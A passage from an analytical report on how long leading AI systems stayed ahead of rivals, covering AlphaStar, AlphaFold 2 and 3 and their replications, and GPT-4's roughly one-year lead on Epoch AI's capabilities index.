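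They then made three changes. They trained some exploiters on particular human strategies, so that the main program met more varied opponents. They used hand-written rules to teach the main program basic facts, such as which unit counters which, because it would have needed huge numbers of games to discover them itself. Late in training, they kept each new version close to the previous one, which made learning more stable. After 57 days the program could beat Grandmaster players. DeepMind's published method had failed with little compute, but new ideas made up for much of the shortage, as KataGo's did in Go.

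By the four signs above, DeepMind's lead in StarCraft was partly contested. There were teams, competition entries and a published failure. Tencent and SenseTime were large companies, but neither had much to gain directly from a StarCraft program. SenseTime presented DI-star partly as an advertisement for its services to game developers. The rivals' known budgets were several times to dozens of times smaller than DeepMind's. The years after the October announcement therefore show how long rivals with modest resources took to match part of the result. A rival willing to spend as much as DeepMind might have done it much sooner.

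Trying to match these results has probably become cheaper. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a much simpler real-time strategy game in seven days on four GPUs, without a league or human games. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

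## Many parts working together: AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed little compute compared with DeepMind's game programs, such as AlphaStar. It trained for about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, while AlphaStar used 3,072. AlphaFold 2's rivals lacked a design in which many new parts worked well together. To match such a system, a rival has to find most of the parts, or substitutes for them, and make them work together. AlphaFold 2 is the best-known AI system of this kind, but DeepMind gave it away seven and a half months after announcing its results, so it is hard to say how long rivals would have needed on their own.

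### Protein structure and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein does in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids, or sequence, is fairly easy, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) note that researchers had found the structures of around 100,000 different proteins but knew the sequences of billions. People had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for more than 50 years.

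A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years since the 1990s. The organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have just worked out but not yet made public, so entrants can't look up the answers. They send out the sequences, typically with a three-week deadline (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*), and independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structures. Most of the leading groups enter, and CASP14, in 2020, had 146 entries, so any leader there had to beat strong competition.

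The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the score as

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of their true positions, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If the four percentages are 50, 75, 95 and 100, the score is 80.

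In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who worked on the same problem, writes that, as a rough guide, random predictions score about 20, predictions with roughly the right overall shape score about 50, and only predictions that also get the small details right score above 90.

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4, and it had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group. Even on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions scored below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. When the assessors first saw the results, one of them said the AlphaFold group was either close to solving the problem or cheating.

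The rest of the field was not about to reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy. After the previous contest in 2018, AlQuraishi did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. He thought the second-placed group in 2020 did about as well as his forecast implied, so he probably had not been too pessimistic about the field as a whole.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

The program turns a sequence into a structure in four steps:

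1. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences, so that corresponding amino acids are in the same column. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Columns that vary together are therefore a clue to which parts are close. Earlier programs reduced this alignment to statistics about pairs of columns, but AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences themselves. It can also use known structures of similar proteins, called templates.
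2. A network called the Evoformer, with 48 blocks, works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. Each table helps to update the other in every block. The network also updates the pairs in triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the entries for A–B and B–C help to correct the one for A–C.
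3. The structure module treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle floating in space. The triangles all start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over eight rounds. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it correct one stretch without dragging the rest along. A technique called invariant point attention makes each triangle respond mainly to others nearby, and it works the same way however the whole protein is turned.
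4. The program feeds the result back into the network and runs it again, up to three more times. DeepMind calls this recycling.

Jumper and colleagues trained the whole network at once to get the final atom positions right. For each amino acid, the training procedure lines up the predicted triangle with the true one, then measures how far every atom is from where it should be. It caps large errors and averages over all the triangles. A prediction scores well only if the surroundings of each amino acid are right, and a mirror image of the correct structure scores badly.

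The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. To get more examples, Jumper and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a network learns partly from predictions made by an earlier version. The first network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the team kept the parts that it predicted with confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from these predictions and 25 percent from real structures. They gave the new network only fragments of the proteins and fewer related sequences, so it could not easily reproduce the old predictions and had to learn something more general.

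During training, the network also had to restore some amino acids that the team had hidden or changed in each alignment. This taught it how related proteins vary without anyone having to specify which statistics to use.

### What each part contributed

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Jumper and colleagues did this for many parts of AlphaFold 2, and AlQuraishi discussed the results in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021).

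| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of two large databases that include DNA sampled from the environment | Mean score falls by 0.4 or 0.7 points |
| Both databases | Mean score falls by 6.1 points |
| Invariant point attention | Almost none |
| Recycling | Small according to AlQuraishi, though Jumper and colleagues say recycling helps markedly |
| Invariant point attention and recycling | Considerable loss |
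| Templates | Little, unless the protein has few known relatives |
| Self-distillation | Considerable loss |

Some parts can substitute for each other. The drops in score from removing each of the two databases separately add up to 1.1 points, but removing both at once lowers the score by more than five times as much. Invariant point attention and recycling both refine a rough structure, so the program can work with only one of them. Testing one part at a time therefore understates how much the parts matter together. A rival could have left out several parts with little loss of accuracy, but only if it had the others that did the same job.

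Other groups had found some of the ideas independently. A team at Facebook trained a network to fill in hidden parts of alignments at about the same time as DeepMind. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had already built programs that learned every step from sequence to structure, although neither was competitive. AlQuraishi had also spent two years on networks that handle rotation in three dimensions, and said that being beaten to it was painful. This supports the view that several groups soon reach the same idea, at least for the individual parts of AlphaFold 2, though nobody else had combined them.

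AlQuraishi thought the DeepMind paper contained enough new material for six or seven good papers. After reading it, he estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to produce something equivalent. He had first guessed ten years, and a friend had guessed two. These are guesses about what would have happened without DeepMind, not about how quickly a rival could respond to its announcement. But AlQuraishi knew the competing work well and had no obvious reason to flatter a company that had overtaken his own research.

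He expected the software engineering to be the hardest part for universities to copy, harder than the computing. DeepMind had a stable team of full-time specialists working towards one goal, while university laboratories depend on students and junior researchers who leave after a few years and need publications of their own.

### RoseTTAFold: working from a talk

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 conference, which opened on 30 November 2020, but gave only an outline of the method. AlQuraishi complained that the talk contained almost no detail. After the 2018 contest, DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold well enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away.

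The most successful attempt to catch up came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had finished second. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas the team took from the talk, including using raw alignments and training the whole network at once. The team had to work out for itself how to connect the parts, and tried many ways. Its program, RoseTTAFold, works on the sequences, the pairs and the three-dimensional structure side by side, and passes information between all three.

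Baek and colleagues published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021. On the CASP14 targets, it clearly outperformed the other leading programs but did not match AlphaFold 2. They suggested several possible reasons: their GPUs had too little memory for larger networks, their design was different, and DeepMind had used far more computing for each prediction. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU after its database search, while DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days.

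The last explanation now looks weak. Jumper and colleagues found after the contest that they could stop averaging repeated runs, which made the network eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. It could then predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one GPU. The remaining gap probably came from the network's design and training, including the limits memory put on its size.

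RoseTTAFold shows that a strong group could get much of the way to matching AlphaFold 2 in under eight months from a few hints. We can't tell how much longer a full match would have taken, because DeepMind published its own paper the same day.

### Rebuilding a program that was already free

DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 2 network and the code for running it along with the paper. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper before publication, says DeepMind had planned the release well before RoseTTAFold appeared. DeepMind did not release the code for training the network or the alignments it had used. Anyone could now predict structures, but only DeepMind could easily train a modified version for another task, as it did to predict how several proteins fit together.

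Two groups rebuilt what was missing. In July 2022, *HelixFold*, from the Chinese company Baidu, reported accuracy on par with AlphaFold 2 (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2022). Training took 5.3 days, about half the time AlphaFold 2 had taken. That November, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2022) posted a preprint on OpenFold, which AlQuraishi helped to lead. OpenFold copied AlphaFold 2's network exactly, so trained parameters from either program would work in the other.

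OpenFold shows how much work remained even with the method public. Its training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to the journal version of *OpenFold* (2024). That is about 2,100 GPU-days, less than an eighth of what ELF OpenGo needed to become superhuman at Go, though OpenFold used newer chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $100,000.

Preparing the alignments took much more computing. The sequence databases were public, but lining up the relatives of a single protein can take several hours. *OpenProteinSet* (2023), which describes the data, reports a total of more than four million hours of computation, or over 450 years if the jobs ran one after another. The collection covers about 140,000 protein chains of known structure and 16 million groups of related sequences. The team selected about 270,000 of those groups for self-distillation.

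Training was also unstable for Ahdritz and colleagues. Of five test runs with DeepMind's procedure, which capped large errors for a whole batch of proteins at once, two learned quickly, two learned late and one had not learned properly by the end. When the team capped large errors for individual proteins instead, all 15 of their runs learned quickly. They could not tell whether the original problem came from AlphaFold 2's method or from a mistake in their own code.

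OpenFold's accuracy was very close to AlphaFold 2's. On 90 protein segments from the 2022 CASP contest, OpenFold's mean score was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. But OpenFold was not a fully independent replication, because the team used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures for self-distillation. Training a first network of their own to predict them would have cost too much.

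OpenFold also offers some evidence that a shortage of data had not been the main barrier. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one version on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 percent of the usual number. It scored 0.64 on a different accuracy scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 contest. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different proteins, but it suggests that the new design mattered far more than a larger collection of structures.

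### Why release hides the length of the lead

By the next contest, CASP15 in 2022, AlphaFold 2's accuracy was no longer unusual. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, found that no group stood out and that the best groups did somewhat better than the standard AlphaFold 2. Most of the best groups had built on AlphaFold 2 by searching more databases for related sequences, running the program on several different alignments or combining its predictions with those of other methods. The best entry that did not use AlphaFold 2, a new version of RoseTTAFold from Baker's laboratory, ranked 28th of 118 groups.

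Within two years, most of the leading groups had adopted AlphaFold 2, so the scores alone might suggest that the field had caught up. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review from January 2024, still recommended using AlphaFold 2 to predict the structure of an individual protein and putting effort into a better alignment.

| Date | Event | Months after the CASP14 conference |
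|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | RoseTTAFold comes close but does not match AlphaFold 2 | 7.5 |
| July 2021 | DeepMind publishes the method and releases the trained network | 7.5 |
| July 2022 | HelixFold matches AlphaFold 2 by rebuilding it | 19 |
| November 2022 | OpenFold does the same | 24 |

AlphaFold 2 led for about 19 months, until HelixFold matched it. The lead was a few months longer if counted from the summer of 2020, when DeepMind submitted its predictions. But only the first seven and a half of those 19 months show how rivals did without DeepMind's program. After that, any group that wanted accurate structures could download it. Few funders would pay for years of work to reach the same accuracy in a different way, and few journals would be very interested in the result.

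The release could have made the lead look longer or shorter. It removed the main reason to compete, which delays an independent match, but it also gave rivals a complete description to copy and a source of training data, which makes replication much faster. HelixFold's 19 months is therefore a poor estimate of how long the problem would have delayed a determined rival. We don't know how long Baker's laboratory, or a company with more money, would have needed if DeepMind had published nothing after the talk.

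AlphaFold 2 also left little room for improvement. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 contest, says that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the structures of single proteins and was often about as accurate as experiments. Researchers moved on to studying how proteins bind to each other and to other molecules.

### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

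AlphaFold 3 is a useful comparison because DeepMind shared it less freely. DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published it in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. The paper described the method in detail, but at first people could use the program only through a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial use. DeepMind released the code that November and gave the trained network to academics who applied for it.

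Drug companies wanted a version of AlphaFold 3 they could use freely, and several groups built one. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described its program Protenix in January 2025. All three developers reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's on at least some tasks. By the developers' own tests, AlphaFold 3's lead lasted as little as four months, and Chai-1 came out before DeepMind had released any AlphaFold 3 code.

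Requiring a full match gives a much later date. In February 2026, a *Nature* news report reprinted as Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'* said that programs modelled on AlphaFold 3 had "come close to fully matching its performance". That month ByteDance released Protenix-v1, which was intended to match AlphaFold 3's performance with the same training data, network size and computing per prediction, according to The Daily Pac's *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1* (2026). If Protenix-v1 was the first full match, AlphaFold 3's lead lasted 21 months.

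Most of these programs were close imitations. The blogger seongokryu points out in *Protein AI Part 9* that AlphaFold 3, Boltz, Chai-1 and Protenix share a core design, which updates a table of pairs in triangles much as AlphaFold 2 does. The imitators could also start from OpenFold and several years of experience with AlphaFold 2. Like Facebook when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, they already had most of the tools and people they needed.

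The AlphaFold 3 case therefore suggests that prepared groups can nearly match a complicated system within months if they have a full description and a reason to compete. It is much weaker evidence about AlphaFold 2, whose rivals had to start from an outline and build most of their tools.

### Programs said to surpass AlphaFold 3

In 2026, the developers of three freely available programs, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, reported that their programs had outperformed AlphaFold 3. ESMFold2 comes from Biohub, a research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded. Protenix-v2 is ByteDance's successor to Protenix-v1, and OpenDDE is a project involving the company Aureka AI.

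The best comparison of the three programs is Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. It tested how often each program correctly predicted the way an antibody attaches to its target, which is important for designing drugs. Tamarind Bio chose the second, harder set of structures so that recent structures the programs might have seen in training wouldn't inflate the results.

| Program | Correct on the first set | Correct on the harder set |
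|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | – | 68.2% |

The newer programs beat AlphaFold 3 by 19 to 28 percentage points on the first set, but on the harder set they ranged from about 3 points behind it to about 7 points ahead. Some of their lead on the first set may therefore come from structures that were in their training data. Tamarind Bio also sells access to the newer programs, and it took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications instead of running AlphaFold 3 again. However, the company says it was sceptical at first because many earlier programs had done worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

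For single proteins, there is less sign of improvement. *Biological molecules as language* reports that ESMFold2 scored 0.89 with an alignment, the same as AlphaFold 3 and Protenix-v1. It scored 0.85 without one, which is useful because skipping the alignment saves a lot of time. On antibodies, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE have probably passed AlphaFold 3, about two years after AlphaFold 3 was published. The evidence for Protenix-v2 is weaker, and none of these results shows that AlphaFold 3 is behind on every kind of molecule.

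Both of the stronger programs also draw on work DeepMind had already published. Biohub trained ESMFold2 partly on the AlphaFold database of predicted structures, and OpenDDE's documentation credits ideas and components from AlphaFold 3, Protenix and OpenFold.

### Isomorphic Labs' unpublished successor

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a more powerful system that it kept for itself and its partners. Its 27-page report gives results but very little detail about the method. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, the company says IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules on examples very different from its training data. The company also reports that IsoDDE estimates how strongly a drug will bind more accurately than Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, and slower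 physics-based methods.

Rivals disagree about what they are missing. AlQuraishi told *Nature* that the results on unfamiliar molecules suggested Isomorphic Labs had done "something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that the company had tried to get private structures from drug companies, so better data might explain some of the improvement. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making progress with public data.

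OpenDDE's developers reported in July 2026 that they had matched IsoDDE at predicting structures, five months after IsoDDE was announced. If they are right, keeping the method secret did little to prolong Isomorphic Labs' lead on that task. But BioAtlas' *Open drug design engines* notes that other groups have not yet tested the claim widely. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE, so they can compare new programs only with the results the company chose to publish. The claim also covers only structures, not binding strength, which matters a great deal for choosing drugs.

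Isomorphic Labs may also be further ahead than its report shows. Its president, Max Jaderberg, says the company has other versions of IsoDDE that use different data, including some for work with its partners. The company announced that it raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026, so it can afford to keep improving them. OpenDDE may have matched the structure predictions that Isomorphic Labs published in February, but there is no good evidence that anyone has matched the whole system.

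## Scale and undisclosed methods: GPT-4's year-long lead

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long list of test scores but almost no account of how it was built. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A rival therefore had to work out the method for itself, and either pay for a training run of similar size or find a way to use less computation. Customers could pay to use GPT-4 but could not download it, so rivals still had a commercial reason to compete, whereas DeepMind had largely removed that reason by giving away AlphaFold 2. Even so, nobody clearly matched GPT-4 until early 2024.

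### What OpenAI published and withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model in a few sentences. GPT-4 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next piece of text in documents from public or licensed sources. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

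OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, design, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. More than a year later, Stanford University researchers who grade developers' transparency still gave the company a zero for disclosing the amount of data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024).

OpenAI was much more open about GPT-4's results than about its methods. The table gives some of the scores, in percent except for DROP, which uses a similar 0-to-100 scale.

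| Test | GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model | Best language model from another developer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0 | 70.7 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5 | 84.2 | 95.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 70.8 | 80.9 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 58.8 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1 | 26.2 | 67.0 |

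The best outside scores come from Google's models, except the HellaSwag score, which comes from Meta's. GPT-3.5 scored about the same as these models on everything but programming, so most of OpenAI's lead on these tests came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The mathematics score somewhat overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had included some of that test's practice questions in the training data.

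The report also explained how OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI trained a series of small models and fitted a curve to their losses:

*L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*

Here *C* is the compute used in training, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. Rivals could conclude that a very large run need not be a gamble, but OpenAI did not publish the software and settings that had made its runs predictable.

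### Dating the lead

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The first model to pass it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's lead at 352 days, from its release to 29 February 2024. That end date comes from Claude 3 Opus's version name. Anthropic released the model on 4 March, so the lead was four days longer.

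The lead grows to 18 or 19 months if it is counted from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. That is a reasonable starting date for GPT-4's ability to pass exams, because OpenAI found that later tuning made no difference, on average, to its multiple-choice exam scores. The tuning did make GPT-4 more useful as an assistant.

However, this longer figure runs from the end of OpenAI's training to Anthropic's release. If Anthropic also waited seven months after training to release its model, the gap is about a year again.

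### How the index scores models

The ECI borrows a technique from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 48 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

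Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using scores from more than 50 benchmarks but not release dates or training compute. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores that are neither very high nor very low.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Google DeepMind, whose parent company was one of OpenAI's main rivals, funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. But the calculation doesn't take into account who made each model, and the code is public.

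### Why GPT-4's score is uncertain

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.9. On benchmarks with slopes like the two above, that difference adds only about 2 to 5 percentage points to the score of a model near 50 percent. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges are 121 to 133 for GPT-4 and 124 to 132 for Claude 3 Opus, so we can't tell from the index which model was better.

The problem is partly a lack of data. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not get scores for the original GPT-4 on three difficult benchmarks, so it used later versions, which may be quite different. The June 2023 update scores 121.7 on the index, four points below the March original. Either the update made GPT-4 worse at these tests or the estimates are off by several points.

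This uncertainty is more likely to have shortened the measured lead than lengthened it. At the low end of its range, GPT-4 would still have been ahead of the best estimates for Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, both from 2023. At the high end, it would also have stayed ahead of Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out 16 months after GPT-4.

### How long later models have led

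No later model had led for nearly as long by June 2026, when Epoch AI's analysis ends. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days from December 2024. Seventeen models had taken the top spot since GPT-4, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The last, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, had led since 23 April and may later have passed o1's 98 days. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place by 23 October, so GPT-5.5 Pro had led for six months at most.

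The seven-week median understates how long rivals took to catch up, because a model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one. Epoch AI's scores and dates show that OpenAI held first place for 216 days, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with four successive models. GPT-4's lead was 3.6 times as long as o1's, but only 1.6 times as long as this 216-day lead.

OpenAI took much longer to replace GPT-4. Its next model to score higher on the index was an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. An earlier version came out in November 2023, but Epoch AI has no score for it. The OpenAI score that rivals had to beat may therefore have barely changed for a year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, Claude 3 Opus was 0.07 units ahead of GPT-4, and the best models usually gained 0.55 units a year. A year after GPT-4, the top score had risen only about as much as it normally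 did in seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that Epoch AI's figures could mean GPT-4 was an outlier or competition has become much fiercer. Both are probably partly true. GPT-4 was far ahead of other companies' models in March 2023, and several companies have since been close enough for small improvements to change the ranking.

Some of the recent changes in leader may also be noise, since Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher by any amount. Indexes sometimes rank the leading models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead on a different index.

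### The rivals

The table shows Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores for GPT-4 and some of the models that followed it. OpenAI has not confirmed the compute estimate for GPT-4, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude 2 speculative.

| Model | Release | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI score (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | – | 21 | 126 (121–133) |
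| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 4 | 3.9 | 119 (116–125) |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 4 | 0.8 | 113 (110–116) |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | 11 | Over 10 | – |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | February 2024 | 11 | 11 | 121 (115–128) |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 12 | – | 127 (124–132) |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 15 | 3.0 | 125 (122–129) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | 38 | 129 (127–133) |

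Google has the best claim to have matched GPT-4 before Anthropic did. It said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, so OpenAI had finished GPT-4 at least eight months before Google finished Gemini. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December and reported better scores than GPT-4's on most of the tests it chose. If we accept the announcement as a match, GPT-4's lead was just under nine months. But the public could not use Gemini Ultra until February 2024, and most people who tried the leading models don't seem to have thought it ended GPT-4's lead.

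Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models closely, wrote on 8 March 2024 in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) that GPT-4 had still been the undisputed champion four weeks earlier. He evidently did not count Gemini Ultra, which had just come out then. He now saw serious contenders from four companies: Google's Gemini 1.5 (15 February), Mistral Large (26 February), Claude 3 Opus (4 March) and Inflection-2.5, from the start-up Inflection (7 March). He doubted that Mistral Large was quite as good as GPT-4, but people he knew who tested models carefully were calling Claude 3 Opus the first model to clearly beat GPT-4.

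This evidence is informal, but it doesn't depend on tests that the developers chose, and it gives almost the same date as the index. Early March 2024 is therefore the best single date for the end of GPT-4's lead.

Meta took four months longer with Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost twice as much compute as GPT-4 and has an estimated score three points higher. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* that by October 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all had models that equalled GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer flagship, on at least some benchmarks. OpenAI was still ahead in reasoning with o1.

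### Chips and money

Rivals may have taken a year to catch up with GPT-4 because few could pay for a training run as large. GPT-4 used about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. Among the rival models of mid-2023, Claude 2 used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute and Llama 2 about a twenty-sixth. Gemini Ultra and Mistral Large, which matched GPT-4 or came close to it in early 2024, each used more than 10²⁵ operations.

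Anthropic in particular had little money by later standards. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, compared with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2023 total had to cover every experiment and training run as well as serving customers.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain Google's delay in matching GPT-4. Google had been designing its own AI chips for years, and DeepMind had used thousands of them at once to train AlphaZero in 2017. Epoch AI's later survey of very large models listed Google, Meta and Microsoft among the developers known to have enough hardware to train them. If Google did not use enough chips on a rival to GPT-4 in 2022, it had probably chosen to use them for something else.

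The amount of compute a rival needed also depended on its methods. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored almost the same as GPT-4 with about a seventh of the training compute, probably less than Anthropic had used for Claude 2 a year earlier. The comparison favours Alibaba, because by then developers could train their models on text that GPT-4 had written and tune them to well-known benchmarks. It still suggests that Anthropic could have come much closer to GPT-4 in 2023 with the compute it had, if it had known what developers knew a year later. KataGo's low training compute led to a similar conclusion about Go.

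### A late start

Perhaps rivals could have built something like GPT-4 sooner but doubted it would be worth the cost, much as Google and DeepMind had underestimated the value of a model like GPT-3. The small models of mid-2023 are consistent with this explanation, at least in the case of Meta, which had plenty of money to train larger ones.

Four companies reached roughly GPT-4's level within three weeks of each other, about a year after its release. We would expect this if they had all expanded their plans in response to OpenAI's success and needed about the same time to carry them out. But a new generation of chips that reached them all at once could also explain the timing.

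There is little direct evidence of what rivals believed in 2021 and 2022, or of when each decided to train a model of this size. Doubts about the payoff could explain why rivals had so little ready when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. They can't explain the whole year it took to match GPT-4, because its release should have removed most of them. The rest of the delay must have had another cause, even if that was only the time normally needed to buy machines, prepare data and train a very large model.

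### Engineering experience

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it described some of the preparation the model had required. Over two years, it had rebuilt all its training software and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. It trained GPT-3.5 as a test of the new system and fixed some bugs it found. The GPT-4 run was more stable than any of OpenAI's earlier large runs.

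This preparation mattered because a very large run is too expensive to repeat with different settings. A team has to use much smaller runs to choose the settings and trust that they will still work at full scale. Meta's troubled training of OPT-175B shows how badly a large run can go without enough practice.

However, rivals clearly did not need two years after GPT-4's release, as they would have if they had all started from nothing in March 2023 and taken as long as OpenAI. Google had already trained the best outside models in OpenAI's comparison, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3. Even Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 by people who had worked at Meta and DeepMind, came fairly close within a year. Inexperience was probably a serious barrier for most companies, but not for the few that competed with GPT-4 in early 2024.

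### Undisclosed methods

OpenAI may also have had better methods than its rivals, since compute alone did not guarantee a match. Mistral Large used about half as much compute as GPT-4, and its estimated score is five points lower, though the ranges overlap. Inflection-2 also used more than 10²⁵ operations, but only its successor made Willison's list. Differences in data, design or tuning could account for these shortfalls, but OpenAI did not disclose those details for GPT-4.

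The best argument against this explanation is that rivals caught up while OpenAI was still keeping its methods secret. Several companies found good enough methods within a year, by their own research or by hiring people who already knew them. This fits the view that several groups soon reach the same idea but doesn't prove it. The rivals may have used quite different methods, and they were secretive too. Willison noted that none of the four contenders came with a clear account of its training data.

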